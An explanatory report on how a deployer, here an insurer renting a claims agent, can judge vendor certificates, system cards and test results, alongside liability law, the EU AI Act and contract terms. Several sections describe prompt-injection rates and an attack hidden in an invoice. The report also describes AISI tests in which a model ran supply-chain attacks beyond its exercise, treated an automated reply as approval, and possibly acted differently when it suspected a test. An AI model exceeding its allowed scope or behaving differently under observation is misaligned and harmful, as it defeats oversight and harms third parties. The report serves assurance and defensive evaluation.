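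A vendor can hold a certificate without having every safeguard in place. AIUC treats human approval for sensitive tools as a supplemental control and mechanisms for human intervention as optional, so the insurer has to check which of these the vendor selected.

Zeltser's main concern about AIUC-1 is incentives. The vendor decides what counts as an agent, chooses which one to certify and picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. That gives AIUC an incentive to test well, but only for agents it insures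 and losses its policies cover.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and does not claim that a certificate is sufficient. It told the Financial Stability Board that provider certificates, model cards and system cards do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It also warned that relying on a few assurance firms or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence".

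Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the platform had certified its own demonstration agent, the insurer would learn something about the platform's safeguards but not whether the policy lookup returns a start date.

A system card is a developer's report on its own tests of a model and the model's safeguards. It can include figures missing from the certificates, such as how often injected instructions succeeded in the developer's tests. But the developer chose the tasks, tools and harness. Hsu and colleagues would use such results as an input to a claim about a deployed agent, but would never substitute them for that claim.

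### Evidence of a process and evidence of a failure rate

Most of the evidence that providers give their customers shows that procedures are followed but doesn't measure how well the agent performs. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company reviews its agent's logs every week without finding out how often the agent is wrong.

CoSAI's evidence requirements have the same limitation. They sort evidence into five categories: governance (such as policies), technical (configurations), operational (logs), assessment (penetration tests) and attestation (SOC 2 reports). The amount of evidence required depends on the agent's autonomy. At L4, the claims agent's level, the deployer needs permission lists with regular access reviews, full action logs, tests of each escalation route, and a kill switch test every month or after each deployment.

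CoSAI also sets minimum evidence for each type of vendor:

| Vendor | Minimum evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Model provider | Model cards, documentation of training data, bias evaluations, red-team results, a list of software components |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of penetration tests, agreed incident response times |
| Agentic provider | Documentation of the agent's behaviour and override mechanisms, SOC 2 Type II report |

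Red-team results come closest to a failure rate, but they come from the model provider and measure failures under attack. On the day the agent paid for the laptop, everything on the list could have been in order, and the kill switch would have worked, but nobody had a reason to use it.

Ordinary audit sampling doesn't solve this problem. If the claims agent misjudges 1 percent of claims, or 20 a day, an auditor who checks 25 claims at random has about a 78 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 25) of finding no errors. A sample of 25 is reasonable for finding out whether staff routinely skip an approval step, but it is far too small for detecting errors this rare.

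### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu, a former acting head of the regulator of US national banks, and his colleagues propose a document, the Agent Reliability Profile, that would fill part of this gap. Each profile describes one deployment, with a particular model version, harness, set of tools, credentials and environment, and a named owner. It states that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, a claim that a test can disprove. The proposal was circulated as a working draft in September 2026. Three of its six authors, including Hsu, are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

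For a deployment D, the boundary has five components:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent cannot act) to T4 (the agent acts without approval at the time of action, and software blocks anything outside the limits). O is the operational design domain, the setting in which the agent is meant to work, including the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls on the agent.

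The claims agent is probably at T3, the tier for agents that do a whole task but ask a person for help in defined cases. Its domain might be household water-damage claims in one country, under policies in force when the damage occurred. Its permitted actions include reading records and moving funds, and the draft classes moving funds as irreversible. Its controls include the $500 limit, the restricted credential and the sandbox.

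The full Profile adds four things to this boundary:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with the source of each item. F is a set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions. Good average results cannot make up for failing one. V specifies how long the claim holds and which events void it, and I identifies the issuer, the method and the signatures.

In the draft's two examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, the Profile is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Events that would ordinarily void a Profile include a new use case, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. The claim also stops applying if the agent operates outside its boundary.

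A Profile has one of three assurance levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The level can differ across the four axes of autonomy, domain, actions and controls, and the headline level is the lowest of the four levels. If an assessor had verified the claims agent's controls at Level 3 but the insurer had only documents for the agent's domain, the whole Profile would be at Level 1.

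This rule would suit the laptop claim, since the failure was in the domain, not the controls. A Level 1 Profile could correctly include the requirement that policies be in force on the date of the damage and still fail to reveal that the lookup never returned a start date. A Level 2 test might reveal this, because the draft requires scenarios with outdated or inconsistent data.

The evidence must also show how reviewers behave. At T2, a person has to approve every material action. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. They suggest checking reviewers by occasionally giving them harmless but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect.

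A Platform Baseline Profile sets an upper limit on what any agent on a platform can do, and an agent's own Profile can inherit the baseline's controls by referring to it. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, and customers could then compile Level 1 Profiles for hundreds of agents at low cost. But the baseline covers only containment, not the quality of any agent's work. A defect in the baseline would also undermine every Profile that depends on it, and the draft lists this as a limitation.

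The harder problem for the insurer is finding out when a Profile has become void. The draft mostly discusses platforms that financial firms such as Stripe and BNY run for their own staff, who can see changes to them. But the insurer rents its platform. If the provider altered the harness without telling its customers, the change would void the Profile and the insurer would go on relying on it.

The draft reports no trial. Its two completed examples are illustrations, and it describes compiling Profiles for real deployments as the next step. The proposed programme would first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. It would then measure how much work Level 1 Profiles take, and could stop if they take too much work or don't help anyone decide. The draft also doesn't settle how often to repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies, so even a Level 2 Profile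 might not give the insurer a usable failure rate.

### Accepting or refusing an inherited claim

The insurer can apply the same discipline without waiting for a standard, by running five checks on each claim it wants to inherit.

1. **Scope.** Find the exact service, version and configuration in the evidence. If the agent uses something that the evidence doesn't name, the claim does not cover it.
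2. **Date.** Compare the period that the evidence covers with today's date, and list the changes since then. For a provider's bridge letter, record that no auditor stands behind it.
3. **Assumptions.** List every complementary customer control and every subcontractor that the auditor left out. Give each one an owner and a form of proof.
4. **Evidence of operation.** Establish whether someone tested the control in use or only read about it. If the claim is about how often something fails, get the number of trials, the number of failures and the tasks involved.
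5. **Detection.** Name the person who would notice if the claim stopped being true tomorrow, and how soon. If only the provider could notice, the insurer needs a promise of prompt notice.

A claim that passes all five is safe to inherit until the next change or review date. If a claim fails on something the insurer can fix, the insurer can accept it provided the insurer makes the fix. Otherwise the insurer should refuse the claim. It can still use the platform, but it should design the agent's limits as though the control did not exist.

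The platform's claim that it isolates sessions would pass conditionally. A Type II report names the service and the auditor tested it, but the insurer still has to open a separate session for each insurance claim, get a current statement covering the ten weeks since December, and assign someone to compare claims and sessions daily. That comparison would catch the insurer's own mistakes, but only the provider could detect a leak between two customers' virtual machines, so the insurer also needs the provider to promise to report one.

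Suppose a system card reports that the model resisted 99 percent of injected instructions. The developer tested an earlier version of the model, with different tools and on tasks that did not include insurance claims. A successful attack on the claims agent would look like an ordinary payment, so nobody would notice if the agent resisted only 90 percent. The insurer should not inherit the 99 percent figure, and it should add a daily limit on total payments to the $500 limit on each payment.

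## What contracts, regulators and courts leave with the deployer

An insurer can delegate small claims to a rented agent, but courts and supervisors rarely let it transfer accountability as well. If the agent mishandles a claim, the insurer usually still has to answer to the policyholder and the supervisor. A contract can shift some of the cost to the platform afterwards, but it doesn't change whom the policyholder can sue.

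### Blaming the software in court

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay the few hundred dollars in dispute.

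In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

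The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada was the only respondent, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a software supplier should share the cost. Still, the reasoning would apply easily to a claims agent that wrongly told a policyholder that a burst pipe was covered.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The ban applies to the model provider, the platform and the insurer.

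California's ban on the autonomous AI defence leaves other defences available. Under the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a commentary for deployers, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

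Suppose the insurer puts 50 claims in one session, one claimant's bank details leak into another claimant's file, and the person whose details leaked sues in California. The insurer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, and blaming the platform would probably fail because its session isolation worked. If the isolation had failed, the insurer would have a serious comparative fault defence, but it would need records to prove the failure, and most of them would be on the platform's servers.

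The $380 laptop payment is different because only the insurer lost money. Whether the insurer can recover it therefore depends mainly on its contract with the platform.

### What the EU AI Act requires before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance and defines "provider" in its own way. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that assembles a claims agent from rented components could therefore be that agent's provider.

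Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it falls under certain product-safety laws or if its intended use is in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims, so the claims agent is probably not high-risk.

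In either case, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires companies that make general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* are mostly technical. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, number of parameters, maximum input size, licence and the origin of its training data, but not test results or failure rates. Evaluation results go into a separate file, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. A regulator could therefore obtain a figure that the insurer has no express right to see. The insurer could reply that a good understanding of a model's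 limitations requires knowing how often it fails. That seems a reasonable reading of Article 53, but the annex doesn't settle the point.

The documentation also goes to system providers, not to deployers. If the platform counts as the agent's provider, the model's maker must give the documents to the platform, and the insurer has to ask the platform for them.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

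The insurer's position changes if it finds a new use for the agent. Suppose it instructs the same agent to set prices for health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways in which a deployer takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
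- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third would cover the insurer's new use, since the provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. The insurer would have to meet the Act's requirements for the whole system, including the parts it can't inspect. The platform would no longer count as that system's provider, but it would have to cooperate. Since the amendments of July 2026, cooperation has expressly included providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

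These are the things the insurer would most like for its ordinary claims agent, but Article 25 gives it a right to them only if it takes on much heavier duties. The platform can also refuse to cooperate at all if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the platform's terms could therefore leave the insurer with none of this evidence.

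A separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. It exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches, and the final law does both. However, a written agreement is unlikely to help an insurer whose use of the platform already breaks the platform's terms.

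A company that trains a model further might become the model's provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not address who is responsible after such a change. The test the paper discusses depends on whether the modification used a third of the computing power that went into the original model. An insurer that only writes instructions and connects tools does not train the model.

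### A deployer's own duties, and when they start

Deployers of high-risk systems have duties of their own even if they don't modify the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

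If the claims agent were high-risk, two of these duties would apply to the insurer only for the data and logs it controls. The first is to ensure that input data is relevant to the system's purpose. The insurer controls its policy lookup, so the missing start date would be its own failure. The second is to keep automatic logs for at least six months. With a hosted agent, many logs are on the platform's servers, so the more a deployer relies on the platform's records, the less this duty requires it to keep.

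If a financial institution is already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law, complying with those rules counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for systems covered by product-safety laws begin on 2 August 2028.

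Systems already in service by then are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For a hosted agent, the exemption could depend on whether a new model or harness counts as a significant design change. A deployer might therefore lose the exemption because of an update it neither chose nor noticed.

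The Act's division of roles may suit agents poorly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act specifies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, and that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers. They also argue that making providers disclose more does not solve the problem of responsibility split among many firms. The laptop claim supports this point, because even perfect documentation of the model would have contained nothing about the insurer's lookup.

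Deployers add to the problem when they misread the law. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes deployers who treat compliance as "the vendor's job". The practitioner advises firms to collect evidence of how they themselves use, monitor and log each system.

### How US bank regulators treat a vendor's model

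Banks have bought models from outside firms for decades, for example to predict which borrowers will default. From 2011 the main US guidance on such models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance under the title *Model Risk Management* (2026).

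Under the guidance, the principles of model risk management still apply when a vendor withholds its code, data or methodology as proprietary. A bank should understand the vendor's model, including its design, the data behind it and its performance. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate it. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify its adjustments, and evaluate them as part of the validation. After validation, the bank should keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for purpose.

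One of these checks, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened, so the bank can do it without access to the vendor's code. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 100 of a bank's 5,000 small-business borrowers will default in a year, and 200 do. The model may have worked well on the vendor's data, but the bank now knows that it underestimates risk among these borrowers. The bank can then adjust the output, ask the vendor for a correction or stop using the model.

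The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are objective, know the subject and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An employee who finds a fault in a vendor's model but can't get anyone to act on it doesn't meet this standard.

However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical fraud score that a bank buys, but not an agent it rents to handle disputed payments. According to the same footnote, banks' existing risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that generative and agentic tools are still subject to supervision, under the expectations that apply to banks in general. It adds that the regulators plan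 to ask for comments on banks' use of such AI.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance is weaker than a rule, because it states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. US regulators expect banks to validate vendors' models locally, but they have not put that expectation in writing for agents and do not enforce it directly for other models.

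Some parts of the guidance could transfer to agents better than others. A bank is unlikely to get the training data of a leading commercial language model, and the data would be too large to review anyway. Outcomes analysis transfers much better. The insurer isn't a bank and has no duty to follow the guidance, but its auditors do much the same thing when they compare paid claims with policy contracts.

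European rules are firmer. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit. In Britain, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), the boards of banks and insurers likewise cannot outsource their responsibilities. Both regimes apply whether or not the service uses AI, so neither has the gap for agents found in the US guidance.

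### What a contract can move to the platform

Once the insurer has paid a policyholder or paid a fine, its contract with the platform determines how much it can recover. The most important terms cover warranties, liability caps, audit rights, and notice of changes and incidents.

A cloud provider may sell its service "as is", or it may warrant that the service will perform materially as its documentation describes. The warranty is better for the customer, but it might not help with the laptop claim, because the documentation describes sessions, credentials and tool calls, and all of them worked as described on 10 March. To recover the $380, the insurer would need a warranty about the agent's decisions. A platform has good reason to refuse one, because it doesn't control the policy lookup or the insurer's instructions.

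Cloud contracts often cap liability at the fees the customer paid over a prior period, such as twelve months. Suppose the insurer pays the provider $300,000 a year and a faulty harness update makes the agent approve every claim. The insurer could lose $1 million in a day and recover at most $300,000 under a twelve-month cap. Negotiating a higher cap might take months and fail. The insurer could set a daily limit on total payments without anyone else's consent, and that would reduce the same loss.

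A customer's audit rights depend on its bargaining power and its regulator. A platform with thousands of customers would rather send them all the same audit report than let each one inspect the platform's servers. An insurer under DORA has a stronger argument for inspection, since paying claims is plausibly a critical or important function. The contract should address permission to run security tests separately and expressly.

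The contract's notice clause needs careful drafting because a platform can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. If the clause requires notice only of new model versions, the platform could replace the harness or rewrite a filter without telling anyone. A more useful clause would cover any change that could alter the agent's behaviour, give the insurer time to retest, and let it stay on the old version in the meantime. Platforms that continually improve their harnesses may resist keeping old versions available, since they would have to run several at once.

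European data protection law sets a minimum for incident reporting. A company that processes personal data for another must tell that company about a personal data breach without undue delay. But if an injection filter stopped working for a week and no personal data leaked, the platform might have no duty to tell anyone, and the insurer would go on paying claims on the assumption that the filter worked. The contract should therefore define an incident to include the failure of any safeguard that the insurer relies on.

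An insurer with a small account may have to accept the provider's standard terms. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for suppliers of high-risk systems, which smaller customers could cite in negotiations, but those terms wouldn't cover a household claims agent. An insurer that can't get notice of changes should assume that changes happen and test on a schedule.

### Which risks belong upstream

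There is a good economic case against making every deployer check everything. Suppose 1,000 firms rent agents built on the same model, and each spends $20,000 a year testing whether the model obeys instructions hidden in documents. Together they spend $20 million a year, largely to find the same weaknesses, and none of them can retrain the model. If the model provider could find and fix those weaknesses for $2 million, leaving the job to its customers would be wasteful. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a weakness in the model, that is usually the model provider.

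The argument depends on the provider having a reason to spend the $2 million. If the weakness costs its customers $50 million but liability caps limit their combined claims to $1 million, the provider saves money by not fixing it, unless it would lose customers or damage its reputation. Caps therefore weaken the case for relying on upstream controls, even when controls are cheapest upstream.

Local validation takes less work when the failure depends on facts that only the deployer has. An insurer could test a single claim and discover that its lookup omits the policy's start date, while the platform would have to study every customer's database to find the same fault.

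Performance can also change with the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. With better models and oversight tools, results improved substantially in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is one anecdote, but local validation is meant to catch this kind of result, since tests in Anthropic's offices could not have shown how the agent would fare with the newspaper's staff.

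For the claims agent, the division might look like this:

| Risk | Who can reduce it most cheaply | What the insurer still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model obeys text hidden in an invoice | Model provider, through training; platform, through filters | Limit what a deceived agent can pay |
| One customer's data leaks to another customer | Platform | Get a promise of prompt notice |
| A harness update changes decisions | Platform, by testing before release | Retest on its own claims |
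| The lookup omits the policy's start date | Insurer | Correct the lookup and test it |
| The agent misapplies an unusual policy clause | Insurer | Compare decisions with signed policies |

Regulators' demands for local validation make most sense for the last three rows. For the first two, one good test would be nearly as useful as a thousand separate ones, provided deployers received the results. The US bank guidance is compatible with this approach because it accepts validation by outside parties. Several insurers could pay one laboratory to test the model they all rent, and each could spend the savings on checking its own claims.

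## Why a provider's test results may not hold for the deployed agent

If several insurers pay one laboratory to test the model they all rent, each must still decide whether the result applies to its own agent. The same is true of a provider's published figures. Each figure is the failure rate of one version of a model, in one harness, with particular tools and safeguards, on a chosen set of tasks. The insurer wants the failure rate of its own agent, which may differ in all of these respects.

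Prompt injection is one example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of injected instructions in an internal test, up from 96.23 percent. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims contain such an attack. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21 percent, one attack would succeed about every five days, compared with almost four a day at the older rate.

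This calculation treats the claims agent as if it were the system OpenAI tested, so the true rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI runs many of the card's safety tests without its production safeguards, which would make the model look worse than it is in use. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also based its internal injection tests on that attacker, so an attacker using other methods might succeed more often.

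### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Computer scientists handle this situation with assume-guarantee reasoning. A component comes with a guarantee that applies only if a list of assumptions about its surroundings holds. Whoever builds the component into a larger system has to show that the assumptions hold there. If they don't, the component may still work, but the guarantee is no longer a reason to expect it to.

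The car industry deals with a similar problem. Under ISO 26262, its safety standard for electronic systems, a supplier can develop a part such as a microcontroller without knowing which car it will go into. The standard calls this a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, for example that other software will react within ten milliseconds when the chip signals a fault. The carmaker then has to confirm each assumption for its own design. If the software takes fifty milliseconds, the carmaker has to change the car or the part, or show that the delay does no harm.

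The insurer is in the same position as the carmaker but has worse documentation. System cards describe how developers ran their tests, but they usually don't list conditions for a customer to confirm.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to agents more strictly. The agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects limits agreed in advance, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The guarantee holds even if an attacker has hijacked the agent, so replacing the model would not void it. It does depend on accurate descriptions of what the tools do, and the design specifies who is responsible for each such assumption.

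The laptop claim shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose the contract allows payment only if the policy was in force on the date of the damage, and the lookup's description wrongly says that "active" means the policy was in force on that date. The agent could supply a valid proof, and the Airlock would let the $380 payment through even if the policy was not in force.

### Correcting for a different mix of claims

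A measured failure rate also depends on the tasks in the test. The overall rate R is a weighted average:

R = Σ sᵢ × rᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of tasks that are of type i, and rᵢ is the failure rate on tasks of that type.

Suppose a provider tests a claims agent and finds that it wrongly decides 0.1 percent of ordinary claims and 4 percent of manipulated ones, meaning claims with forged documents or hidden instructions. The provider's test set is 95 percent ordinary and 5 percent manipulated:

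0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

At 2,000 claims a day, that is about six wrong decisions. If 30 percent of the insurer's claims are manipulated, the rate is more than four times as high:

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.27%

The insurer would get about 25 wrong decisions a day from the same agent.

The insurer can make this correction only if the provider publishes the rate for each type of claim, not just the 0.295 percent figure. The insurer also needs to know its own mix of claims, which is difficult because a successful manipulation appears in the ledger as an ordinary payment. Each extra percentage point of manipulated claims adds about 0.8 wrong decisions a day. Deploying the agent can also change the mix. Once people learn that software pays claims under $500 without human approval, dishonest claimants have a reason to send more of them, so the share of manipulated claims measured when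 human handlers decided every claim may soon be out of date.

The types may be too broad. The laptop claim counts as ordinary because nobody forged or hid anything. But if every ordinary claim in the provider's test came from a policy that was years old, the 0.1 percent rate would be no evidence about claims for damage that happened two days before a policy began. The correction works only if the claims within each type are similar in the test and in deployment.

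### Why a new tool breaks the correction

Now suppose the insurer gives the agent a tool for emailing repair shops to confirm their invoices. The agent uses it on 5 percent of claims, all of them previously ordinary. The provider never tested such claims, so their failure rate, r₃, is unknown:

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% + 0.05 × r₃

If r₃ could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the overall rate is between 0.29 and 5.29 percent, a range too wide to be useful.

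Even that range assumes that the old rates still hold, and they may not. A shop's reply is also untrusted, so claims that used to contain one untrusted document now contain two. The agent can also now leak one claimant's bank details by emailing them to someone else. The provider's test would have recorded no such leaks because the agent couldn't send email at the time.

The database company Oracle reports that in 17 percent of cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, the tools needed for the legitimate task were also sufficient for the attack. In the remaining cases, the attacker needed additional tools, which the agent's owner might later add for a good reason.

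### The same model in two harnesses

Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much a harness can affect a model's score. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the model's best score was 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize released both scores on the same day.

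The two figures come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

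An earlier experiment suggests why this helps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored poorly. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

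OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Scores from different harnesses can't be meaningfully compared. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits it made the same comparison.

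The relevant score for the insurer is the one from the harness most like its own. If the insurer replaced the platform's harness with a loop its engineers wrote, and that loop discarded old messages, its agent could perform much worse than the published results. But the tests used puzzle games, which differ greatly from insurance claims, so the insurer can't use these results to estimate how many more claims its agent would get wrong.

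Coding tests have produced similar gaps. Oracle cites a 2026 preprint in which the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.1 percent of tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. In another experiment, changing only the processor and memory limits moved scores by six points. An agent that runs out of memory halfway through a task can look like one that quit early. Oracle sells products for building harnesses, but it acknowledges that no published study isolates which part of a harness improves scores.

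### The same model with its filters off

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave the model a security exercise inside a simulation and switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software other people use, on targets outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

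A deployer can't use 29.2 percent as the failure rate of the product it rents, because that rate was measured with the classifiers off and the product includes them. The published results don't include a rate with the classifiers on, so the deployer can't assume they reduce it to zero. AISI writes that it deliberately switched off the classifiers in an earlier exercise, and that developers usually deploy these models with filters.

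Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate might have been different if the harness had sent these requests to a person. AISI also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings could be correct, because everyday coding may rarely offer an opportunity for a supply-chain attack, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to build its tests. In the formula's terms, the two tests have very different task mixes, and the model that is safer on one can be more dangerous on the other. A customer that upgrades because the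 new model is "better aligned" therefore still needs results from tasks like its own.

A safeguard's effect also depends on the agent's tools and the attacks it faces. In one experiment that Oracle cites, researchers added a fixed program that refused any action that would break policy. On airline tasks, where the tools enforced little of the policy, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. Where the tools already enforced the policy, the program had almost no effect. In another experiment, a filter that had stopped every attack in a fixed test let 28 percent through after researchers adapted the attacks to it.

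Test environments can contain mistakes too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. A misconfigured router had given both models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no security staff to respond, which made the attack easier. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's published health scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A deployer that had copied the original scores into its own records would need to hear about such corrections.

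### What the provider serves under a model's name

So far the insurer has known which model it was getting. But a customer of a hosted model usually can't inspect it to check this. The customer sends text to an address, called an endpoint, and receives text back.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a way to compare a commercial endpoint with a reference copy of the model it offers. They sent the same prompts to both and collected several answers from each. They then tested whether answers from the same source resembled each other more than answers from different sources, by a larger margin than chance would explain. Of the 31 endpoints they tested, which offered four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released.

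Those results are from the summer of 2024 and don't show how today's endpoints perform. An endpoint may differ because its host compressed the model to save memory or ran it on different software, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean the host was dishonest or the answers were worse. But a test of Meta's original weights was a test of a slightly different system from the one running at any of those 11 endpoints.

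Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that audits of this kind, which rely only on a model's text, need many queries and can miss subtle substitutions, such as a host swapping models on only some requests. One alternative is attestation, in which the hardware issues signed evidence of the software it is running. The Airlock uses attestation so that both parties can check the program before they sign.

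If its model's weights are secret, the insurer also has no reference copy. It can save today's answers and compare them with next month's answers to the same prompts. That might reveal a change, but it can't show whether today's model is the one described in the system card.

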